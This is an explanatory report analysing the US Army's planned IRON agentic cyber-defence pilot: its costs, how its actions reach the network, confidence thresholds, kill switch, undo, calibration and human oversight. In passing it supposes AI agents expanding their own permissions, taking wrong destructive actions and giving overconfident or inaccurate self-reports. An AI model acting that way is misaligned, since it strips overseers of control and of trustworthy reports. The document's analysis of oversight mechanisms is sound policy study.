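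*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found something similar for questions that require combining several facts. Across three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of tokens for reasoning. The paper's explanation is the data processing inequality from information theory. Suppose one agent reads the records X and sends a summary Y to another agent, whose verdict Z depends only on Y. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, so the verdict can't reflect anything in the records that the summary left out. The inequality holds, but it doesn't settle which arrangement works better, because an agent reading a very long record may overlook the line that matters, and a good summary can make that line easier to find.

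Neither study tested agents on security alerts, but *CORTEX* did, and it produced substantially fewer false positives than single-agent systems. Tsegai and colleagues provide the most useful numbers because they removed AIDA's agents one at a time and ran each version on the same 300 alerts, 54 of which came from an attack. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Version of AIDA | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246 harmless alerts) | Tokens per alert |
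|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

All four versions also used the Executor and the shared file. The full team caught no more attacks than the Strategist alone, but it raised four fewer false alarms and used about five and a half times as many tokens. With samples this small, the overall difference between the two could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the Judge reduced false alarms, which rose from one to nine when the Adversary made the final decision instead.

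Tsegai and colleagues tried five standard ways of running an agent on the full set of alerts, and each missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. The Strategist alone still did much better, so much of AIDA's advantage seems to come from its rules for collecting and recording evidence, which a single agent can also follow. The alerts came from one recorded attack on a test network, mostly noisy scanning of a website, so the exact scores may not carry over to the Army.

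On this evidence, accuracy is a weak reason to give IRON many agents, except to add one independent check before a serious decision. Better reasons are that separate agents can handle separate alerts at the same time, the Army can buy them from different companies, and it can give each one only the permissions it needs.

### What the tokens would cost

Language model providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. In August, Sok warned companies against showing the Army a pilot that looks great and then presenting "an inflated cost at the end", and he asked them how they would keep token costs down.

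Agents use many tokens because they usually reread the record of their work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the tenth step reads 10,000, and the ten steps together read 55,000. Twenty steps read 210,000, so doubling the length of an investigation makes it nearly four times as expensive, although many providers discount text that the model has just read. Handing work from one agent to another can save money. Two agents that take five steps each and start with a nearly empty record read about 30,000 tokens in total, plus the summary that one sends to the other.

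The Army has not published the number of alerts IRON would receive, so these figures are illustrative. At 10,000 alerts a day, 50,000 tokens per alert and $2 per million tokens, processing the alerts would take 500 million tokens and cost $1,000 a day. If five agents each used 50,000 tokens on every alert, the cost would be $5,000 a day. Alternatively, a cheap filter could look at every alert first and pass on one in ten. The table assumes that the filter reads 5,000 tokens per alert at the same price per token.

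| Design (illustrative) | Tokens per day | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on every alert | 500 million | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| Five agents on every alert | 2.5 billion | $5,000 | $1,825,000 |
| Filter, then one agent | 100 million | $200 | $73,000 |
| Filter, then five agents | 300 million | $600 | $219,000 |

Running five agents with a filter that selects which alerts to investigate fully costs less than running one agent without the filter, because the cost depends more on the number of full investigations than on the number of agents.

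These assumptions are close to what researchers have paid. Using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, AIDA needed 33,942 tokens per alert, which cost about 11 cents, or roughly $3.20 per million tokens. At that rate, 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $1,090. The fivefold increase is also realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well.

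For the Army, $365,000 a year is little, although it is a noticeable share of the $2.6 million the pilot's two awards total. The cost becomes serious if there are many more alerts. If IRON investigated all 1.2 million daily attacks that McPhail cited, at the same 50,000 tokens each, it would cost $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year. Nobody would design it that way, since firewalls already stop most automated probes, but the example explains Sok's worry. A pilot on a small part of the network could look cheap because it handles few alerts.

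A system billed by the token would also cost the most during a large attack, such as the thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks imagined in the April exercise. A fixed daily spending limit would be dangerous, because an attacker could use up the budget with noisy, harmless activity and then begin the real intrusion. It would be safer for IRON to switch to cheaper methods as spending rises and keep full investigations for the most important machines. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) tested a version of this idea. In its system, a language model trained to balance performance and cost chooses which expert models to call. The system did better than the best single expert with a generous budget and still performed well with a small budget.

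If token prices fell, the Army's bill would not necessarily fall by the same proportion. Attackers will probably keep getting better models, so the Army will want to upgrade too, and a better model may cost more per token. With cheaper tokens, the Army might also investigate alerts that IRON would otherwise have ignored.

On classified networks, the Army may not pay by the token. It could run a model on its own computers, which costs roughly the same on a quiet day as on a busy one. A surge of alerts would then create a queue instead of a larger bill, and the queue could be worse. Crogl's release notes mention a small example, in which an agent sometimes can't start because no computing capacity is free. The software now tries again before giving up. AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert, so 10,000 alerts spread evenly over a day would keep only two copies busy. If they all arrived within an hour,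 the Army would need about 35 copies.

A suitable model need not be large. On the 300-alert test, AIDA scored the same with Qwen3.5 9B, which can run on a single graphics processor, as it did with GPT-4.1. The Army is unlikely to use Qwen to defend its networks, because it comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. But larger size did not reliably mean better performance among the other open models either, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did far worse than the nine-billion-parameter Qwen. The Army would have to test each candidate model on Army alerts.

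Tokens are only part of the cost, and perhaps not the largest part. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that a lone attacker can deploy an agent with very little infrastructure, while defenders have to integrate theirs with existing systems, validate it and coordinate its use across an organisation. Much of that work needs people, so cheaper tokens would barely reduce its cost.

### Does better accuracy need more tokens?

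A Chinese trade journal's comment on Griffin, in Sina's *情报洞察｜美国陆军启动“狮鹫项目”以构建AI智能体网络自主防御体系* (2026), predicts that the Army will face a dilemma because more accurate detection often costs much more. This is plausible, since a careful investigation needs more searches than a quick one. But results from Tsegai and colleagues suggest that how a system uses its tokens matters more than how many it uses.

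They rated each method with an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real; 1 is perfect. The standard method that used the fewest tokens, 5,075 per alert, made a few searches and gave a verdict in one pass. It scored 0.744. The standard method that used the most, 33,438 per alert, wrote checking questions for itself, answered them and revised its verdict. It scored 0.371. AIDA used 33,942 tokens per alert and scored 0.958. It used them for further searches and an independent challenge, while the 33,438-token method mostly went over its own conclusions again.

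The cheap method's results show the risk of filtering alerts. It passed on about 11 per cent of the alerts, close to the one in ten in the illustrative example, and discarded 40 per cent of the attack alerts. It could not have caught every attack alert at that rate, because attacks made up 18 per cent of the sample. Attacks should be a much smaller share of the alerts on a real network, so a filter might pass on one alert in ten and still keep nearly every attack. The Army would have to check this by regularly investigating a random sample of the discarded alerts in full. In the illustrative example, investigating one per cent of the 9,000 discarded alerts would add $9 a day to the cost.

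Extra tokens are easiest to justify just before IRON does something disruptive. In the 300-alert test, AIDA's full team cost about $29 more than the Strategist alone, at the price Tsegai and colleagues paid, and raised four fewer false alarms, or roughly $7 for each one avoided. That would be poor value if a false alarm only created a ticket that an analyst closes in a minute, but very cheap if the false alarm would have disconnected a server that a unit in the field relies on.

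## How does a decision become an action on the network?

Once IRON had judged an alert to be a real attack, it would send a command to one of the Army's existing tools, and that tool would make the change, such as cutting off a laptop or blocking an address.

In zero-trust design, a policy decision point (PDP) decides what should happen, and a policy enforcement point (PEP), such as a firewall, carries out the decision. The US standards agency NIST, in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), compares the pair to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area, so NIST wants checkpoints as close as possible to what they protect.

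A PEP normally holds a request until the PDP allows or denies it. NSA's *Capability 6.1*, guidance on automation in zero-trust networks, gives the example of someone who tries to reach protected data from a device the organisation doesn't manage. The PEP checks with the PDP and denies access. The guidance also describes a simulated attack in which the PDP detects odd behaviour by a user who is already connected and instructs the PEP to end the connection. IRON would mostly work as in this second example, because it starts from an alert. Public summaries of the Army's call mention PEPs but don't describe IRON as a PDP. The term still fits, because IRON would make the decision and other tools would enforce it.

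DefenseScoop names two PEPs: Tychon, which administrators use to manage large numbers of computers, and Microsoft Defender. It calls Defender an antivirus tool, but Microsoft sells several products under that name, and the Army presumably means Defender for Endpoint, the one that can isolate a computer. Such tools block many attacks on their own, so IRON would have to check what a tool has already done before sending it an order.

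### Few commands, powerful credentials

Separating the agent from the tools that carry out its decisions limits what the agent can do. It can request only the operations that a tool offers, and the engineers who build the connection can restrict it to fewer. If the connection to Defender allows only "isolate" and "release", an agent that wrongly decides to wipe a server cannot do so. An agent with an administrator's command line could enter any command. The tool also keeps its own log, so the Army gets a record that the agent did not write.

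A PEP is also limited by its location because, as NIST points out, it can apply a policy only to traffic that passes through it. A firewall at the edge of a base can stop a laptop from contacting an attacker's server abroad, but not from reaching a server in the next building if that traffic never passes through the firewall. IRON therefore needs PEPs inside the network as well, though old equipment that cannot run endpoint software may not have one.

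However, a PEP checks only the sender's identity and permissions before carrying out a command, not whether the command is wise. Under the NSA guidance, security tools should identify themselves to one another with certificates or tokens (digital passes, unrelated to the tokens a language model reads), which administrators must keep valid and revoke when necessary. If IRON had a pass to isolate any Army computer, an agent that misused it or an attacker who stole it could shut down much of the network. Permission to patch is even more powerful, because software that installs patches runs with an administrator's rights, and anyone who controls it may be able to install other software too.

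The usual remedy is to limit each permission's scope and duration. NSA's *Capability 5.1* recommends considering "just-in-time" access, in which a person or program gets extra privileges for one task and loses them when the task ends. IRON might get permission to isolate one named laptop for the next five minutes. The component that issues these permissions would then control what the agents can do, so it should be ordinary software with fixed rules. Otherwise, an agent that reasons badly could expand its own permissions.

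ARCYBER already restricts what Task Force Lexington's agents can do. According to Lawrence, Eubank said that the command treats each agent like a human operator and that "they're only allowed to do so much". The Army has not said what permissions IRON's agents would have. The API and MCP links that World Wide Technology and Crogl are building would probably carry IRON's commands as well as its searches, although the executive quoted by Harper mentioned only connecting agents to "tools and data".

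### Which actions could IRON take?

DefenseScoop reports that IRON's commands cover seven functions "for now", including temporary firewall blocks and patching. IC News adds isolating hosts and blocking malicious traffic. The firewall blocks and traffic blocking may be the same function, so public accounts identify either three or four of the seven. The others might include disabling a user's account, stopping a program or quarantining a file, which commercial response tools commonly offer, but this is a guess.

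Defender isolates a computer by ordering the software on it to drop all network traffic except the software's own connection to the management service. The computer stays on, so analysts can still examine it remotely and any hacking tools in its memory remain as evidence. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to disable the software before the order arrives. The Army could then switch off the computer's network connection from outside, but that would also cut the link analysts use to examine it.

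A firewall block is a new rule that drops traffic to or from a particular address. Many firewalls let a connection continue if it began before the rule existed, so the system may also have to end open connections. Attackers can rent a new address within minutes, and the old one may belong to a cloud company that hosts thousands of harmless websites, so there is good reason to make blocks temporary. A mistaken block then expires without anyone having to remove it, and the firewall doesn't fill up with old rules that people are afraid to delete. If "blocking malicious traffic" is a separate function, it might include refusing to look up an attacker's domain name, which would still work if the attacker moved to a new address.

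Patching replaces faulty software with a corrected version. It differs from the other actions because it doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. During an attack, it would mainly protect other machines with the same flaw. It is also possible only if a patch exists, and the attackers who broke into DIVD used flaws that had none.

The Army has published no timings for these actions. The table gives rough values for commercial tools in general.

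| Action | Time to take effect | What it disrupts | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Seconds to a few minutes, if it is online | The user's work; if it is a server, the work of everyone who relies on it | Send a release command |
| Block an address at a firewall | Seconds to a few minutes | Any legitimate service at that address, for everyone behind the firewall | Delete the rule or let it expire |
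| Install a patch | Minutes to hours, often with a restart | The program during installation, and anything that doesn't work with the new version | Uninstall the patch if possible; otherwise restore a backup |

The quickest actions are also the easiest to reverse, which suits a system meant to act in seconds. Patching will be the hardest to fit to the call's requirement for an "undo" function, because some patches convert data to a format that the old version cannot read, and a restart erases the evidence in memory. Even an action that is simple to reverse can do harm before it is undone. If IRON isolates a server while a unit is requesting a medical evacuation, releasing the server ten minutes later restores the connection, but the request may already have been delayed.

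### A hypothetical case from alert to reversal

The case of the supply clerk shows how these steps might fit together. Everything in this version is hypothetical, including the times.

At 09:14:00, an intruder with the clerk's password logs in to her laptop from abroad. An unfamiliar program starts at 09:14:50 and connects to a supply server at 09:15:30. The SIEM groups the three resulting alerts into one case, which reaches IRON at 09:15:45.

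IRON's agents gather context. The clerk's unit has no record that she is travelling, and the program is not on the list of approved software. The endpoint monitor is working, so the lack of further alerts from the laptop is at least weak evidence that the intruder has done little else there. The inventory lists the laptop as an ordinary office machine, but three units order spare parts through the server.

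At 09:16:05, IRON concludes that this is an attack. It chooses to isolate the laptop and block the foreign address for an hour, but leaves the server to an analyst because isolating it would affect many other people. Ordinary software confirms that Army policy allows both actions at this level of confidence.

IRON then opens a service ticket and sends the isolation command to Defender. The command identifies the laptop by a permanent device number, because its network address may have changed. Defender replies that it has accepted the command, which means only that the command is in a queue. An agent that treated this reply as success could move on while the intruder was still active, so IRON keeps checking the command's status. It also checks a network sensor, which shows at 09:16:30 that the laptop is exchanging data only with Defender's management service. If other traffic had continued,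 IRON would have tried another PEP and called a person.

The response has taken two and a half minutes from the login, faster than any human team could expect to manage. But the intruder reached the server a minute before the isolation took effect and may have left something there. The intruder can also still use the stolen password on another computer until someone disables the account or changes the password and ends any open sessions.

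None of the actions the Army has publicly named would do that. If account control is among the unnamed functions, IRON could do it in seconds. If it isn't, IRON would have to pass the ticket to the staff who manage accounts, which would be slower and leave the intruder with a working password in the meantime. For attacks with stolen logins, whether IRON can control accounts may matter more than how quickly it can isolate a machine.

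That afternoon, an analyst confirms the attack, a technician reinstalls the laptop's software, and the clerk gets a new password. The analyst then orders the laptop's release. IRON sends the command, checks that the laptop can reach the network and that its endpoint monitor is reporting, and closes the ticket. The firewall block expired hours ago. If the clerk had only been travelling without telling her unit, the analyst could have ordered the same release as soon as the clerk phoned to complain.

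### Service tickets as an audit trail

The Army wants every action to have a service ticket, the kind of record that help desks use to track repairs. Technicians could then find out why a computer has lost its connection by looking in a system they already know. In the clerk's case, a useful ticket would contain the three alerts, the results of each search, the verdict, the exact commands, Defender's replies and the name of the analyst who approved the release.

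IRON should open the ticket before it sends the command. If it crashed in between, the Army would have a ticket for an action that never happened, which is much better than an isolated computer with no explanation. Ordinary software should copy the commands and replies into the ticket. A language model could add a readable summary, but its account of its own reasoning may not match what led to the verdict.

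The requirement as reported covers actions, and dismissing an alert may not count as one. If IRON had decided that the clerk was travelling, it would have sent no command and might have left no ticket, even though an investigator would later need to find a wrongly dismissed alert. Crogl's product records all its queries and results, so the pilot may keep a record of dismissed alerts even if the contract doesn't require one.

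An intruder who read the tickets would also learn what the defenders had noticed and which machines they had isolated. DIVD's attackers got in through its ticketing system, so the Army will need to protect this part of IRON as carefully as it protects the agents.

### From fixed scripts to language models

The idea of separating sensing, deciding and acting is at least a decade old. The Department of Homeland Security and the NSA started the Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense project (IACD) in 2014. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory's *IACD Baseline Architecture* (2017) describes sensors that supply data, a framework that enriches it, a decision-making engine and "actuators" that respond. A common interface connects different companies' sensors and actuators, much as APIs and MCP would in Griffin. The argument from speed also predates Griffin. *Active Cyber Defense*,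 an earlier account of the military's plans, called for automated responses in "cyber-relevant time".

Security teams apply these ideas with security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which follows fixed scripts called playbooks. A playbook for the clerk's case might isolate any laptop that has a login from an unfamiliar country and an unknown program within ten minutes of each other, unless the laptop is on a protected list. NSA's guidance describes similar automation for a phishing attack, where the system isolates the email, updates the firewall, quarantines affected computers and writes a report.

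In 2020, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked for software to handle the step between collecting events and running playbooks. According to DEFTECH's *DIU Solicitation* (2020), existing tools could collect and connect events and could run playbooks, but the military still needed a way to automate the analysis of alerts. The software was to recommend actions and, with prior permission, take them itself. DIU's *Respond Software — Intelligent Security Operations Center* describes the aim as a "virtual tier one operator", a substitute for the junior analyst who sees an alert first.

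Six years later, the Army is asking for much the same thing with Griffin. This suggests that connecting the tools was only part of the problem, though it doesn't prove the earlier product failed, since attackers have become faster and the Army may want more. The new part of Griffin is the language model in the decision-making engine.

An agent can use information that a playbook's author did not anticipate. The playbook above would isolate the laptop of a clerk who was on an official trip and had just installed an update. An agent could read her travel order and the update notice, then close the case. It could also investigate an attack that matches no playbook. These are large advantages on the Army's network, because nobody could write a playbook for every combination of old and new equipment.

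An agent is less predictable than a playbook. A playbook with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations, and engineers can test them all. If one gives the wrong result, they can correct it once and know that it will stay correct. An agent reads free text, so engineers cannot test every possible input, and a small difference in wording can change its verdict. Suppose it misjudges one in 200 variants of the clerk's case. A test of 100 random variants would have about a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of finding no mistakes. Engineers would need about 600 variants for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

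This fits awkwardly with the military's rules for automation. NSA's guidance calls for a process flow for each automated defence task and an independent audit before anyone uses it. An auditor can check every step of a playbook in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. The auditor could still inspect everything around the agent: the seven functions, the permissions, and the software that checks each command against policy. Those checks would limit the damage from a bad verdict, but they wouldn't make the agent's verdicts more predictable.

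The Army could also keep playbooks for simple cases, where they are faster and cheaper than a model, and use agents only when the evidence is ambiguous. For those cases, it would have to judge the agents by their record, as it does with people. ARCYBER already does this with Lexington's agents, which train in a sandbox (an isolated test network) before they work on the real one, while human operators check and retrain them. Eubank said in October that none of them had yet strayed, but he did not say how many cases they had handled.

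## When may the system act without a person?

The Army has not said which of IRON's actions will need a person's approval, but it has described the controls it wants. According to DefenseScoop, Pentagon and Army administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly IRON responds. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have triggered.

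A confidence threshold is the level of certainty that IRON must reach before it may take a given action. The mention of tiers suggests that the Army wants to sort actions by how disruptive they are and require more certainty for the most disruptive. In the case of the supply clerk, a one-hour block on a foreign address might belong to the lowest tier, isolating her laptop to a middle one, and isolating the server that three units use to the highest. The Army has published neither the number of tiers nor any threshold. The text that IC News reproduced also mentions "specified thresholds" for suspicious behaviour, but those are probably separate settings that determine when IRON starts to examine a case.

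Because thresholds are settings, the Army could move from human approval to full autonomy without rebuilding the system. Administrators could limit IRON to recommendations by setting every threshold out of reach, or let it act alone the same day by lowering them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can similarly operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The audit requirement is therefore important, because the Army will need to know who changed a threshold, when, and on whose authority. It would also be sensible to require two people to lower a threshold in the highest tier.

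### What the kill switch and the undo can do

The kill switch would not reverse an isolation that had already taken effect. As reported, it might not stop low-tier actions either. Letting those actions continue would make sense if IRON had misclassified one server during a real attack, because the Army would still want its other defences, but it would be a problem if IRON were blocking hundreds of harmless addresses one after another.

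The Army also needs to define "pending". An endpoint tool may accept IRON's order to isolate a laptop that is turned off, then carry it out when the laptop reconnects hours later. The switch therefore has to cancel orders waiting in other tools as well as those in IRON's own queue. Canceling a patch is harder, since stopping an installation halfway can leave a program that doesn't run.

In most accidents, the operator will take longer to notice the problem than the switch takes to work. Suppose an error in the inventory leads IRON to isolate ten healthy computers a second. If the operator takes two minutes to notice and the switch takes five seconds to work, IRON will cut off 1,250 computers, only 50 of them during those five seconds. An automatic limit would help more. If ordinary software blocked more than 20 isolations a minute without approval, the same error would cut off about 40 computers.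 But a large attack could require more than 20 isolations a minute, so someone would have to be available to raise the limit.

The switch should also work even when the agents malfunction. One way is to withdraw the digital passes that let IRON give orders to other tools, which doesn't rely on a language model to follow an instruction. The government also has to control the switch. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. It also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

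Undo reverses a command after it has taken effect, so it cannot make up for what people missed in the meantime, as with the delayed evacuation request. A technician who lost a remote session halfway through a repair would have to start again, even if the command were undone.

Even restoring a setting can be complicated. If two agents isolated the same laptop for different reasons, reversing the first order should not release it. Undoing an action is also a security decision, because an administrator who reversed everything IRON had done in the past hour would reconnect the intruder's laptop along with the healthy ones.

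### How certain should IRON be?

Whether IRON should act at once or ask an analyst depends on the downsides of each choice. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, and D the harm of acting when there is no attack, such as the work a clerk loses when IRON isolates her laptop. Let w be the burden of asking an analyst, and d the damage an intruder does while IRON waits for the answer. Assume for now that the analyst is always right and that acting at once prevents all of that damage.

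If IRON acts at once, it does harm only when there is no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. If it asks, it always pays w and also suffers d when the attack is real, so the expected cost is w + pd. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p)D < w + pd,

which rearranges to

p > (D − w)/(D + d).

A fast attack can justify acting on an alert that is probably false. With D = 100 and w = 2, the threshold is 0.65 when waiting causes a loss of 50, but it falls to 0.16 if a faster intruder raises that loss to 500. At the lower threshold, about five in six of IRON's immediate actions would be mistakes, but each mistake causes a loss of only 100, while stopping a real attack without delay prevents a loss of 500.

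The next table applies the formula to three actions, keeping w at 2. The costs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Action | Harm if there is no attack (D) | Threshold for a slow attack (d = 50) | Threshold for a fast attack (d = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one address for an hour | 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Isolate an office laptop | 100 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Isolate a server that several units use | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

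These differences are the reason to have tiers. If IRON estimated a 60 per cent chance of a slow attack, it should block the address at once but ask a person before isolating the laptop or the server.

A second threshold separates asking a person from closing the alert. If an unstopped attack would cause a loss of L, closing the alert has an expected loss of pL, so asking is better when p > w/(L − d). With L = 1,000 and d = 50, this threshold is about 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. For the laptop in a slow attack, IRON would then close the alert when p is below 0.2 per cent, ask when p is between 0.2 and 65 per cent, and act when p is higher.

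The damage done while waiting also depends on how quickly the analysts answer. If an intruder does 10 units of damage a minute, d is 50 when they answer in five minutes and 500 when they take 50. To act on the same alert without a person, the system might need to be 65 per cent certain on a quiet weekday but only 16 per cent certain when thousands of other alerts are in the queue. If the thresholds adjusted automatically to the queue, attackers could flood the analysts with alerts until IRON started cutting off healthy machines. Letting people set the thresholds avoids this, but they could hardly work out new ones during a 12-minute attack. The Army could prepare one set for normal days and another for emergencies, and have an officer choose between them.

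IRON could also isolate the laptop and ask the analyst at the same time. Both choices would then include w, so it cancels out and the threshold becomes D/(D + d). If the analyst could release a healthy laptop within minutes, D might fall from 100 to 10, and the threshold for a slow attack would be 0.17. Being able to undo the isolation dependably therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. It makes much less difference for a server that may be carrying an urgent message, because isolating the server could do the most harm in the first minute.

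In practice, nobody can measure a delayed medical evacuation and a stolen password on the same scale, but the formula can still show what a threshold assumes. An administrator who sets 0.9 for laptops, with D = 100 and w = 2, assumes that waiting for an analyst does about 9 units of harm, less than a tenth of the harm of wrongly isolating a laptop. That assumption is hard to defend if attackers can reach a second machine in under a minute.

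### Can the Army trust IRON's stated confidence?

All of this assumes that p is accurate. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the alerts it rates 80 per cent likely to be attacks, about 80 in 100 should be attacks. A system can rank alerts well from most to least suspicious and still be badly calibrated.

Overconfidence does the most damage in the highest tier. Suppose IRON reports 97 per cent confidence for a group of alerts of which only 60 per cent are real. For the server in a slow attack, IRON would act because its reported confidence is above the 95 per cent threshold. The expected loss would be 400, compared with 32 if it asked a person. For the laptop in a fast attack, the error would make no difference, because both figures are above the 16 per cent threshold.

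The best-known research on language models is discouraging, although it tested older models on general questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on exam questions after its initial training, but much less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were usually overconfident, and most of the percentages they gave were between 80 and 100. If IRON's agents behaved the same way, a threshold of 0.95 would not reliably separate good verdicts from bad ones.

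Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses. A vendor that judged its agents only by the share of alerts they classified correctly would create the same incentive.

AIDA, the alert-sorting system, once rated a series of harmless mail logins as an attack with 95 per cent confidence. A well-calibrated system should be wrong in one of every 20 such cases, so that single mistake is not evidence of bad calibration. The Army would need many cases to judge AIDA's calibration. In 100 alerts rated at 95 per cent, a well-calibrated system would usually make between one and nine mistakes, so the Army could not distinguish a system that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 92 per cent of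 the time, but it could with 1,000 alerts.

Engineers can correct confidence figures that are consistently wrong. For example, if only 70 per cent of alerts rated at 95 per cent are real, software can replace 95 with 70 before comparing the figure with the threshold. But the correction may stop being accurate if the vendor updates the model or the share of alerts that are real attacks changes. In AIDA's 300-alert test, that share was 18 per cent. Evidence that justified 65 per cent confidence there would justify only 8 per cent on a network where one alert in 100 was an attack. During a large attack, when more of the alerts are real, the confidence figures would be too low and IRON would act less often than it should.

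The Army hasn't said how IRON would calculate its confidence. IRON could use simple rules instead of a probability from a model. For example, it could isolate a laptop only if two independent sensors agreed, and a person could decide what to do about any server on a protected list. Such rules are cruder than a probability, but an auditor can check whether IRON followed them.

### Approval, supervision and responsibility

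Pugh said in August that Griffin's agents would "autonomously respond in conjunction with a human operator", and perhaps later without one. He didn't say what the operator would do. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. The Army's call is for a system that carries out defensive actions automatically, which seems closer to the second. A kill switch for pending actions would also have little purpose if a person already had to approve each one.

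Eubank has spoken mainly about responsibility. In August he said that ARCYBER's staff meet every day to decide on guardrails for the agents already in use, and that they ask whether a human should answer for a given risk or an agent could. So far, a human answers for every risk, and the command has not "turned any agents loose to assume risk", DefenseScoop reported. A human can answer for an agent's actions without approving each one, as a commander does for a sentry's decisions. A commander could answer for IRON's actions in the same way after choosing its limits and seeing how it behaves within them.

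Requiring approval for every action takes time and may provide less protection than it seems to. Joey Gagnard, a columnist, warns in The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense* that punishing a commander who ignored an AI system and then lost would teach others to follow such systems blindly. An analyst would face similar pressure. If she refused to isolate a laptop and the intruder spread, the ticket would show her refusal, but if she approved a needless isolation, she could point to IRON's recommendation.

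Suppose the analyst approves all of IRON's correct actions and nine in ten of its wrong ones. Asking her then prevents only a tenth of the harm from wrong actions, so D effectively shrinks from 100 to 10, and the threshold for isolating a laptop in a slow attack falls from 0.65 to 0.13. Between those two figures, the Army would do better to let IRON act at once than to wait for her.

It would be better still to have IRON request approval only in uncertain cases. An analyst who must approve everything sees mostly obvious attacks and gets used to clicking "yes". If she reviewed only uncertain cases, she would have to say no often enough to stay alert. The Army could also include a few requests that it knew to be wrong and count how many she refused.

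There are good reasons to keep the analyst involved. She may know things that sensors don't record, such as that a unit is in the middle of an operation, and she can phone the clerk. Her mistakes also tend to affect one machine at a time, while a fault in IRON could cause the same error on thousands. Dotterrer and colleagues add that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems or create gaps for an attacker, so operators need to understand why an agent acted and whether to intervene. Gagnard thinks it is legally unclear whether the developer, the operator or the commander is responsible when an autonomous agent makes an error, and he doubts that an investigation would accept "the algorithm made a choice" as an explanation.

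Dotterrer and colleagues point out, however, that agents may avoid some of the errors people make under stress. They also say that commanders will not deploy agents they don't trust, but the experience needed to write good rules for agents comes only from deployment. The Army could use tiers to build both trust and experience. It could begin with a person approving every action, compare IRON's recommendations with the analysts' decisions, and then let IRON act alone, starting with the actions that would do the least harm if wrong and are easiest to reverse. Each tier would need its own evidence, because a good record with short firewall blocks would not show that IRON could be trusted with a server.

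### What do the rules require?

Pugh acknowledged in August that there were "different levels of policy and legal questions" about responses without a human operator, according to AFCEA. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably would not cover IRON even without the cyberspace exclusion.

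Even for weapons, the directive does not require a person to approve each use, but it does require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

One of the directive's exceptions resembles the case for Griffin. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Systems that defend a base or a vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need this approval if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. The Pentagon has already accepted supervised autonomy, then, where people would be too slow. The comparison is imperfect because such a weapon fires at something coming from outside, while IRON would mostly cut off the Army's own computers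 on suspicion that an intruder controls them.

Trump's June order gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive, and Just Security described the update as still pending in July. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could weaken testing and human judgement over the use of force, and asked what safeguards would apply.

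Congress was also considering new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but in July it was unclear whether the Senate's draft would become law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These disputes are mainly about weapons. A revised directive could extend to cyberspace capabilities, but Trump's order doesn't call for that.

More relevant to IRON is the order's requirement that military AI be controllable. It defines this as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. An audit trail, a kill switch and an undo function could meet that definition even if no one approves actions in advance. The order also called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, again by 3 September, and for a classified annex, so some of the rules that govern IRON may be secret.

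The Army's authority to defend its own network is less contentious. US joint doctrine distinguishes defensive measures inside the military's own networks from responses on other people's networks, which need separate orders. All the actions the Army has publicly named for IRON take place on Army equipment. Blocking a foreign address, for example, changes an Army firewall and leaves the foreign computer untouched. The laws of war, which Dotterrer and colleagues discuss at length, matter much more for agents that attack.

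The Army has not said whose decision would prevail if people inside it disagreed about whether IRON should act. NETCOM runs the network, ARCYBER will operate IRON, and Pentagon administrators will also be able to adjust the thresholds. A field commander may depend on the server that IRON is about to isolate.

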